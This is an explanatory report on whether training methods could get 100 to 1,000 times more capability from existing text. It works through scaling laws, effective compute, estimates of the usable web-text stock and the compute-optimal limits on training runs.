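# How much more capability AI training could draw from existing data

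## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building one, developers run a huge amount of text (web pages, books, code, scientific papers) through the program and adjust it to improve its predictions. This stage requires both text and computing power, or "compute". Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, say that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year.

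If both trends continue, developers will have far more compute than they can use on fresh text. One hopeful answer is that current methods extract only a small part of what models could learn from existing text, and that better or heavier training could draw two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) more capability from it. Testing this claim requires defining its terms first, because capability has no unit. People who make the claim may also mean that models could reach the same capability with less compute or less text, or that they could become more capable by training with more compute on the same text.

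### What a training run consists of

Before training, software splits the text into tokens. A token is often a common word or a piece of a rarer one, and is on average somewhat shorter than a word. The model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training slightly changes the parameters so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability.

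The loss measures how far off the predictions are. It is the average, over many positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08, and the loss drops to about 1.39 if that probability is one in four. Researchers usually compute the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it.

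Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For pre-training they use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads. A footnote in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from Magic, a small company that builds coding models, explains the 6. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many operations, so the total is six per parameter per token.

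For example, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design activates only 49 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only the active ones. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Scaling laws and the compute-optimal split

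A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the losses and fit the formula to them. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study called Chinchilla, after its model. In its formula, loss is the sum of a term that shrinks as parameters increase, a term that shrinks as tokens increase, and an irreducible loss that no amount of data or model size removes.

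Such a formula turns the planning of a training run into an optimisation problem. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C. A developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, but either extreme wastes compute. Compute-optimal training uses the split in between that gives the lowest loss. The Chinchilla study found that this was about 20 tokens per parameter, with parameters and tokens growing at comparable rates as the compute budget grows.

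Developers often depart from that split on purpose by training a smaller model on more tokens, a practice known as over-training. A smaller model costs less to run once customers are using it, and that saving can outweigh a less efficient training run. At 20 tokens per parameter, DeepSeek's budget of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been enough to train a model of about 280 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has about a sixth as many active parameters and was trained on about six times as many tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. The comparison is rough because the rule of 20 comes from models that use every parameter for every token. Kim and colleagues describe ratios as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter in practice.

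### A unit for capability

Loss has a unit, but people want a model that can do things, and nobody has found a natural scale for that ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) came about as close as anyone. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. Ratios are meaningless on such a scale, so no score could show that one model is "a hundred times more capable" than another. The statistical model fits the data equally well if one stretches the scale or adds the same number to every score, so the paper had to choose a zero, and it used the difficulty of one particular test. With that zero, GPT-5's score is 1.7 times GPT-4's, but adding ten to every score would reduce the ratio to 1.09.

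Differences between scores are more useful, and they can be related to compute. Within families of models built to the same recipe, Ho and colleagues treat capability as rising linearly with the logarithm of training compute. With their average slope, a hundredfold increase in compute adds about 0.77 points and a thousandfold increase about 1.16. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 points, so an increase of that size in compute very roughly matches the step from one to the other. The gain could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.4 points, however, because the slopes differ among the three families they measured.

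The same change gives different multiples on other measures. Ho and colleagues also map their score to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. On that mapping, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the tasks about 17 times longer, and a thousandfold increase makes them about 70 times longer. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives an openly speculative estimate for models near the level of top professionals. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would add roughly 1.2 standard deviations of skill within a profession, and would also give three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast.

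Evidence can test the claim, then, only if the factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to inputs. The usual measure is effective compute, which is the compute that a fixed reference method would need to match a given result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, in its simplest form, as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over the reference method. For example, the company Magic matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4-Pro, measured by loss on text kept out of the training data, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic's run used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of physical compute, which is equivalent to nearly 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute with DeepSeek's recipe as the reference.

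The number depends on what one measures, so a single headline factor averages over a good deal of variation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, points out that effective compute is always relative to a chosen measure of performance. Magic's own multiplier over V4-Pro is 48 on private code, 45 on recent research papers and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Among the research papers alone, it ranges from 21 in mathematics to 120 in computer science.

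*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but notes two weaknesses in the measure that matter more here. Efficiency gains may vary with the scale of training, and progress may be faster in reducing the resources needed for old capabilities than in reaching new ones. Magic's fiftyfold saving shows that a known result now takes fewer resources. That isn't enough to support the claim about existing text, which concerns results that no one has yet reached with that text.

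When the data is fixed, a method's effective compute means the compute that ordinary training would have needed to match it with an unlimited supply of new text. The unlimited supply is necessary because if ordinary training had only the existing text, and had already learned what it could from it, no amount of extra compute would let it match a better method. The better method's effective compute would then be infinite, which is useless as a measurement.

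### Three readings of the claim

The most familiar reading of the claim is that training could reach the same result with 100 to 1,000 times less compute, a gain in compute efficiency. To measure such a gain, researchers train models with an old and a new recipe at several compute budgets, find the smallest budget at which the new recipe matches the old one's performance, and divide the old recipe's budget by it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a procedure of this kind, with performance measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests.

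A gain in compute efficiency may do little about a shortage of text. A developer who can train the same model for a hundredth of the price will want to spend the savings on a bigger run, which will need more tokens. The source of the gain also matters. DeepSeek's next model performs about as well as V4-Pro while activating at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits part of the improvement to better curation and a more diverse corpus that includes more than text. The improvement therefore isn't evidence of how much more capability the old corpus could yield.

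The reading of the claim most relevant to a text shortage is about data efficiency: training could reach the same result with 100 to 1,000 times fewer unique tokens. Each token counts once, however often training repeats it. Kim and colleagues measure data efficiency by how many times more text a baseline method would need to match the new method's loss. Comparisons between models and people are usually about data efficiency. In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent in a field, as one definition of intelligence.

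A method can make better use of data but require more compute. Xu and colleagues tested a technique that trains the model on each passage twice, once as written and once with some tokens hidden. They estimate it improves the model about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text would. It also needs an extra pass through the network at every step, so a developer with plenty of text and little compute might reasonably not use it.

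On the remaining reading, the text is fixed and the question is whether developers can usefully spend 100 to 1,000 times more compute on it. They can make the model larger or train it on the text more times; each full pass is an epoch. Ten times the parameters and a hundred epochs instead of one would take a thousand times the compute. Using more compute is easy, but it may not improve the model. If the loss on unseen text stops falling after the fifth epoch, the other ninety-five don't help. Kim and colleagues therefore judge a method by its asymptote, the loss it approaches on fixed data as compute grows without limit.

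The increase in compute used can differ widely from the increase in effective compute. Using a thousand times as much compute on the same text might produce the improvement that twenty times as much would have produced on fresh text, and reporting that as a gain of three orders of magnitude would be misleading. Still, being able to use more compute is valuable in itself. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that better model designs since 2019 have helped mainly by keeping ever larger runs from breaking down, and secondarily by saving compute at a given scale.

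### From tokens to compute

Training compute, measured in floating-point operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND). If parameters and tokens grow by the same factor, compute grows by that factor squared, so the tokens needed grow only as the square root of compute.

| Increase in effective compute | Increase in parameters and in tokens |
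|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of roughly 30 trillion tokens suits a model of 1.5 trillion parameters and a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run with a hundred times the compute would need 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens. If the other 270 trillion tokens don't exist, a method that gets as much from each token as ordinary training gets from ten would make up the shortfall. In that sense, a tenfold gain in data efficiency can substitute for a hundredfold increase in compute.

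Even with a tenfold gain in data efficiency, a developer needs more hardware to reach a hundredfold increase in effective compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines effective parameters and effective data, whose growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Under these definitions, the gain in data efficiency supplies one factor of ten, and a larger model has to supply the other. Training that model takes ten times the original compute if the new method achieves the gain in a single pass over the data, and a hundred times if it needs ten passes.

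The table also shows how far apart the two readings are. A gain of 100 to 1,000 times in effective compute requires a gain of only 10 to 32 times in data efficiency. A gain of 100 to 1,000 times in data efficiency would correspond to 10,000 to 1,000,000 times the compute. Because the compute factor is the square of the data-efficiency factor, using evidence for one reading to support the other misstates the size of the gain.

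All this assumes that parameters and tokens grow together. A developer who holds the model's size fixed to keep it cheap to run needs a hundred times the tokens to use a hundred times the compute. An over-trained model, however, can be enlarged without more text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 670 tokens per active parameter, so it could make the model more than thirty times larger on the same 33 trillion tokens before reaching the Chinchilla ratio, without any new training method. The fair baseline for the claim is therefore a compute-optimal run on the same text, because starting from an over-trained model would count gains available from ordinary scaling as gains from new methods.

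### What counts as existing data

"Existing data" could mean public text read once, or it could also include the same text repeated over several epochs or rewritten by a model into new explanations and exercises. Rewritten text is a form of synthetic data, which is training data that a model or program writes instead of a person. The widest sense also includes a model's own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Training on these attempts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Patel's essay describes it as a way of making synthetic data, in which the developer uses compute to generate many attempts and the checker picks out the good ones.

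These differ in what they can do for a model, and Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) helps to sort them by separating shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Davidson credits this breakdown to Herbie Bradley. More quantity means more of the same kind of data, such as further Wikipedia articles. Higher quality means data that teaches the same skills through better demonstrations, for instance because experts wrote out their solutions step by step or someone filtered out poor examples. Wider coverage means knowledge and skills that the data did not contain before. One of Davidson's examples of a gap in coverage is a collection of finished financial spreadsheets, which doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

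Repetition can at best make up for missing quantity. Filtering raises quality but reduces quantity, and it can't make the text better than the best that people have already written. Rewriting may improve both quality and quantity, for instance by adding steps that the original skipped, but it won't add a fact that neither the source nor the rewriting model contains. Checked attempts can do the most, because they can exceed the quality of any human demonstration and fill in some missing coverage by recording how a solver reaches an answer. Davidson notes that reinforcement learning already exceeds human demonstrations. But checked attempts require a checker and a model that already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise there are no good attempts to select.

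When a stronger "teacher" model rewrites a text for a weaker "student" model, it may pass on what it learned from other text, which makes the student look more data-efficient than it is. The student's compute can be undercounted in the same way. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but only because someone had already trained the larger model. The strict test therefore counts the teacher's text and compute as part of the student's total. It also excludes demonstrations and practice problems that developers newly commission from experts, since those are new human data.

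## How much text exists and how large a training run it supports

Language models learn mostly from public writing on the web. The best-known estimate of how much exists comes from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had, developers would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

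### From web pages to usable tokens

Nobody can count the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues began by estimating the number of pages in Google's index. They picked 100 words of varying rarity, measured how common each was in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate over the 100 words was also about 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate is sensitive to small choices, such as where the result counts come from. Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results for the same words as the programming interface they used.

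The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets derive, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. At those averages, 250 billion pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers instead ran a simulation that varied every input over its plausible range, and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

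For Common Crawl alone, the same method gives 130 trillion tokens, with an upper bound of 260 trillion. The method may slightly underestimate the total, since Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an unfiltered Common Crawl collection of about 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text internet users upload each year and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. That total serves as an upper bound because it includes private platforms that search engines can't reach.

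Much of the raw text does little to improve a model. The researchers judged from published filtering experiments that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. In one of those experiments, Marion and colleagues got their best result by keeping a tenth of the original crawl. Standard filters cut the crawl to a fifth of its size, and a further selection removed half of what remained.

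The last adjustment instead increases the effective amount of text, because a model can keep learning when it trains on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated in 2023 that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes through the data than developers normally make.

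The 300 trillion tokens therefore already include repetition. Twenty percent of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion unique tokens, and repetition multiplies that by three. Multiplying the 300 trillion by a number of epochs would count the repetition twice.

The estimate has changed more because of revised judgements about which text is usable than because the web has grown. In 2022 the same group put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. They had assumed that curated sources, such as books and scientific papers, made up about half of good training data. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

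Closed platforms such as Facebook and the messaging apps each hold something like 1,000 trillion tokens of private text. Adding them to a generous estimate of the public web would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion. The researchers doubted that developers could use much of the private text, because of privacy law, poor quality and the number of competing companies that hold it. Even all of it would allow only about another year and a half of growth at the historical rate. Paying people to write more would also add little. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

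### How much of the stock developers already use

The forecast of full use combines two projections of demand. One extends the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from the 10 trillion tokens typical of the largest sets in early 2024. The other projects training compute and works out how many tokens a compute-optimal run would need. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes:

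D ≈ √(20 × C ÷ 6)

Villalobos and colleagues weighted the two projections equally and found that demand would most likely reach the whole stock in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

This forecast's estimate of how much text exists still holds up reasonably well. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that web text grows by 0 to 10 percent a year. Even at 10 percent, two and a half years of growth would add only about 27 percent, which is small compared with the estimate's tenfold uncertainty range.

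The training sets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than the trend. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens would have reached nearly 60 trillion by 2026. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, according to Nesov, Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek's figure for V4-Pro in 2026 is 33 trillion.

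These figures come from companies that release their models' parameters, but most of the largest runs belong to companies that don't publish the size of their training sets. If the 40 trillion tokens are unique, developers have used about 40 percent of the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens behind the 300 trillion estimate. Comparing 40 trillion with the full 300 trillion would then understate the share as an eighth.

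### The run that 300 trillion tokens support

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model of 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion operations, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 29 times the compute of the largest known training run as of December 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch's database of models.

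That factor is the headroom from ordinary scaling on existing text, with no improvement in training methods. Because compute rises with the square of the tokens, a 29-fold increase in compute requires only 5.4 times as many tokens. A compute-optimal run of GPT-6 Astra's size would need about 56 trillion tokens by the formula above, compared with 300 trillion for the larger run. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 29-fold increase takes a little over two years.

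Because the compute a stock of text can support grows with the square of its size, uncertainty about the stock produces much greater uncertainty about the largest possible run. If the true stock is at the bottom of Epoch's interval, 100 trillion tokens, it supports a run of only 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. At the top, 1,000 trillion tokens support a run about 320 times as large as Astra's. Villalobos and colleagues put the point of full use at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly twice the figure worked out here, because they project a stock closer to 400 trillion tokens by 2028.

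The size of the largest run is uncertain too. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, so a larger run may well exist. The figures also combine pre-training and fine-tuning, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If OpenAI spent a large part of GPT-6 Astra's compute on later stages such as reinforcement learning, its pre-training run was smaller than the total figure and the headroom is larger.

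A leading developer's models can use far less compute than the record training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The same stock of text would support a run 270 times as large as 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that its next big run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would leave room for an 18-fold increase.

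### Why Nesov's figures differ from Epoch's

Nesov (2024), in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, suggests that even with 250 trillion tokens available from the web, it may be better to train on the best 50 trillion five times. Nesov interprets the repetition experiments as showing that five passes seem to work about as well as fresh text, and that fifteen still work acceptably.

Nesov also doubts that 20 tokens per parameter is right for very large runs, and works through examples at 60. At that ratio, five passes over 50 trillion tokens support a model of 4.2 trillion parameters and a run of 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about seven times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch's figures gave 29 times. Most of the difference comes from the higher ratio of tokens to parameters, which lowers the compute by a factor of three. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because five passes over 50 trillion tokens make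 250 trillion, while Epoch has 300 trillion.

With fifteen passes, the model reads 750 trillion tokens and the run grows ninefold to 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, twice Epoch's figure. But this is the compute a developer could use, whereas Epoch's 300 trillion tokens are meant to be as valuable as 300 trillion fresh ones. Epoch assumes that repetition multiplies the value of text by at most five, which would mean that much of the additional compute improves the model little. The same caveat applies to Nesov's most ambitious case, in which training on 100 trillion tokens twenty times, at 150 tokens per parameter, would take 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

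The best ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain because it depends on how quickly the best number of tokens, D, grows with compute, C. Researchers fit this growth as a power law, D ∝ Cᵇ. Parameters must then grow as C¹⁻ᵇ, so the ratio grows as C²ᵇ⁻¹. If b is exactly 0.5, the ratio stays at 20 at any amount of compute. The Chinchilla study's estimates of b ranged from 0.50 to 0.54, and at 0.54 the ratio rises to 64 for a run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

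Other developers' fits fall on both sides. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 gave 0.53, which implies about 41 tokens per parameter at the size of its largest model. DeepSeek's gave 0.47, which would lower the ratio to 12 at about the same compute, and those of the company Imbue imply a ratio of 154. Nearly all of this is extrapolation, since the Chinchilla experiments went up to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, seven orders of magnitude below the run in question. Nesov concludes that the best ratio at high compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200. Choosing a somewhat wrong ratio may not raise the loss much, because the loss seems to become less sensitive to the ratio as runs grow.

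Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's need still more text. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 of the best number of training tokens per active parameter. It was about three times as high for a model that activates one parameter in eight as for a model that activates all of them, and about six times as high for a model that activates one in 32. Multiplying Meta's ratio of 40 by these factors suggests 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

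For a fixed stock of D tokens and a ratio of r tokens per parameter, the largest training run uses 6D² ÷ r FLOP, so doubling the ratio halves that compute. The table applies this formula to Epoch's 300 trillion tokens. Its last two rows use ratios that developers choose to make models cheap to run.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's run |
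|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 29 |
| 40 (Llama 3 fit) | 7.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 14 |
| 120 (one parameter in eight active) | 2.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 |
| 240 (one in 32 active) | 1.25 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 |
| 670 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 450 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2,000 (heavily over-trained) | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 |

If the higher ratios for mixture-of-experts models hold at this scale, the 29-fold headroom shrinks to two- to fivefold, or about a year of growth at the current pace. Capability would fall less than FLOP, because these models gain more capability from each operation. Still, text would run short much sooner than the Chinchilla ratio implies.

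### Small models use up the text first

Over-training has the same effect, and here the developer chooses it. Producing one token with a finished model takes about two operations per parameter. If customers will use I tokens over the model's life, its total compute is:

6ND + 2NI

When I is very large, the second term dominates, and over-training is worthwhile. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's profits on this basis. The most profitable ratio ranged from close to Chinchilla's to about a hundred times higher, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality.

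At five times the Chinchilla ratio, which the forecasters considered reasonable, developers would use the full stock in 2027 instead of 2028, with a run of only about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a hundred times the ratio, they would have used it by 2025. The training sets disclosed in 2025 were far smaller than the full stock, so developers evidently didn't over-train their biggest models to that degree, though they had already done so with small ones. Meta over-trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 nearly a hundredfold and the 70-billion-parameter version about tenfold, both on the same 15 trillion tokens.

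A small model can train on a lot of text with relatively little compute. In Epoch AI's records, Falcon-180B and Skywork-13B, both from autumn 2023, trained on similar amounts of text. Falcon used 3.5 trillion tokens, about 19 per parameter, and Skywork used 3.2 trillion, about 245 per parameter, but Falcon's training took 15 times as much compute.

Training a model of 9 billion parameters on all of Epoch's 300 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of what GPT-6 Astra took. Nesov therefore expects small models to run out of text first. Nesov's extreme case is a model of this size trained on 100 trillion tokens sixty times over, which would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster that already existed in 2024 could have supplied that in three months. Text can therefore limit small models while compute is still plentiful, so methods that get more from the same text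 would be useful for them straight away.

### Limits on moving data, on time and on money

Hardware also limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the largest run current techniques and hardware can complete efficiently in three months is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A compute-optimal model trained with that much compute would have roughly 15 trillion parameters. By coincidence, this limit is close to the 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP that 300 trillion tokens support.

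A larger run is hard to finish in the same time because it needs more chips, and each chip then gets a smaller piece of every calculation. As the pieces shrink, the amount of arithmetic falls faster than the memory traffic. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight and the traffic by a factor of four. Chips must also exchange results with one another. Past a certain point, they spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

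Developers can push past this limit if they accept idle hardware, but latency, the minimum delay before one chip's signal reaches another, eventually imposes a harder one. In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens and adjust the parameters, and the next step can't begin until they finish. In a model with 120 layers, each step involves about 480 exchanges between chips that must happen one after another. At 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least about 4 milliseconds. Epoch AI calculates that with batches of 4 million tokens and three months to finish, the largest feasible model has about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to a training run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

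By the same calculation, a run that relies on human text would stay far below the latency limit. Reading 300 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 75 million steps, which leaves about a tenth of a second per step, and latency would take up only 4 percent of that time. A compute-optimal run at the latency limit would need 8,000 trillion tokens, about 27 times Epoch's estimate of the usable stock.

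The data-movement limit may also shift. Larger batches give each chip more work per step and reduce the number of steps, though beyond some size they improve the model little more than smaller ones do. Epoch AI found that if useful batch sizes grow with the training set as quickly as one 2024 study measured, efficient training would extend to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Training would then run out of text well before it reached the data-movement limit.

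Developers could also train for longer, but runs rarely exceed six months because a model that takes longer may be obsolete by the time it is released. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop getting longer, it expects compute to grow more slowly after 2027, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

Nesov's run of 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 15 million chips, 30 gigawatts of power and about $800 billion to finish in six months on 2025 hardware. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov says it is borderline plausible that a $140 billion system will be built for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, but expects spending to stop rising at that pace by about 2029 unless AI has become an enormous commercial success. Compute for the largest runs would then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and a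 29-fold increase would take ten years.

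## What fitted scaling laws predict when data is fixed

A developer with no new text can still train a larger model on the old text, and the Chinchilla scaling law predicts how much that would help. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this prediction to argue that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data than a compute-optimal model to reach the same loss. The calculation is correct, and a tenfold data saving is equivalent to about 50 times the compute, half of the hundredfold at the bottom of the claimed range. But the formula's constants describe how people trained models in 2022, so the result limits what larger models of that kind can do but leaves open what a different method could get from the same text.

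### The formula and its corrected constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. They equate it with the entropy of natural text. The exponents α and β determine how fast the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β shrink as N and D grow. With an exponent of 0.35, for example, ten times as many parameters or tokens cuts the corresponding term by a factor of 2.2.

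| Constant | 2022 fit | Corrected fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The 2022 constants fitted these runs poorly because the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the original researchers later confirmed. The 2022 paper made the fit worse by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

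The 2022 constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original study.

### The limit for an infinitely large model

At a fixed compute budget, a model that is 1 percent larger can train on about 1 percent fewer tokens. The size term then shrinks by α percent and the data term grows by β percent. In a compute-optimal run, the two changes cancel:

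α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are 1 + β/α times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term varies as 1/D^β, the number of tokens can fall by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 constants this is 1.84 to the power 3.51, or 8.5. With the corrected constants it is 2.05 to the power 2.73, or 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" rounds these up slightly.

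With the corrected constants, the same result implies that an infinitely large model trained on 30 trillion tokens would match a compute-optimal model trained on about 210 trillion. In compute-optimal runs, compute grows as the number of tokens to the power 1 + β/α, roughly the square. The gain in effective compute is therefore 56-fold with the corrected constants and 51-fold with the original ones, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude either way.

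No one can train an infinite model, and gains accumulate slowly as a finite model grows. The table uses the corrected constants to show the predicted effect of starting from a compute-optimal run and enlarging the model while keeping the training text fixed.

| Increase in parameters and in compute used | Equivalent increase in fresh text | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 6.4 times |
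| 100 times | 4.2 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.6 times | 34 times |
| Without limit | 7.1 times | 56 times |

The first tenfold increase in compute is reasonably efficient, because nearly two thirds of the compute is useful. At a thousandfold increase, about 97 percent of it is wasted.

The saving in text looks much bigger for an over-trained model. If a model has m times fewer parameters than would be optimal for its text, its size term is m^α times larger, and the factor becomes:

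(1 + (β/α) × m^α)^(1/β)

DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained on 670 tokens per active parameter, about 33 times the Chinchilla ratio. If a model that activates all its parameters were trained on 670 tokens per parameter, an infinitely large model could match its loss with less than 1/60 of the text. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the infinitely large model would need about 1/150 of the text. In the 670-token case, a compute-optimal model could match the loss with 1/9 of the text, so only the remaining factor of seven comes from going beyond the compute-optimal size.

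### How much loss remains

The data term also shows how much more text could lower the loss. At 30 trillion tokens, it is 0.025 nats with the corrected constants and 0.06 with the original ones (0.07 with the rounded values in the 2022 paper). A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits. Lowering the loss by 0.69 nats doubles the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token, and lowering it by 0.025 nats raises that probability by 2.5 percent.

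A small remaining gap in loss doesn't mean that little is left to learn, because the same formula gives small loss reductions for every recent advance. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal run on 30 trillion tokens is 0.050 nats above the irreducible loss. A thousand times more compute, with all the fresh text it needs, would bring that down to 0.015. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in compute corresponds to slightly more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet here it lowers the loss by less than 0.04 nats. An infinitely large model trained on the original 30 trillion tokens would reach 0.025 nats above the irreducible loss. To deliver the full thousandfold gain on the same data, a new method would have to beat that model by 0.01 nats.

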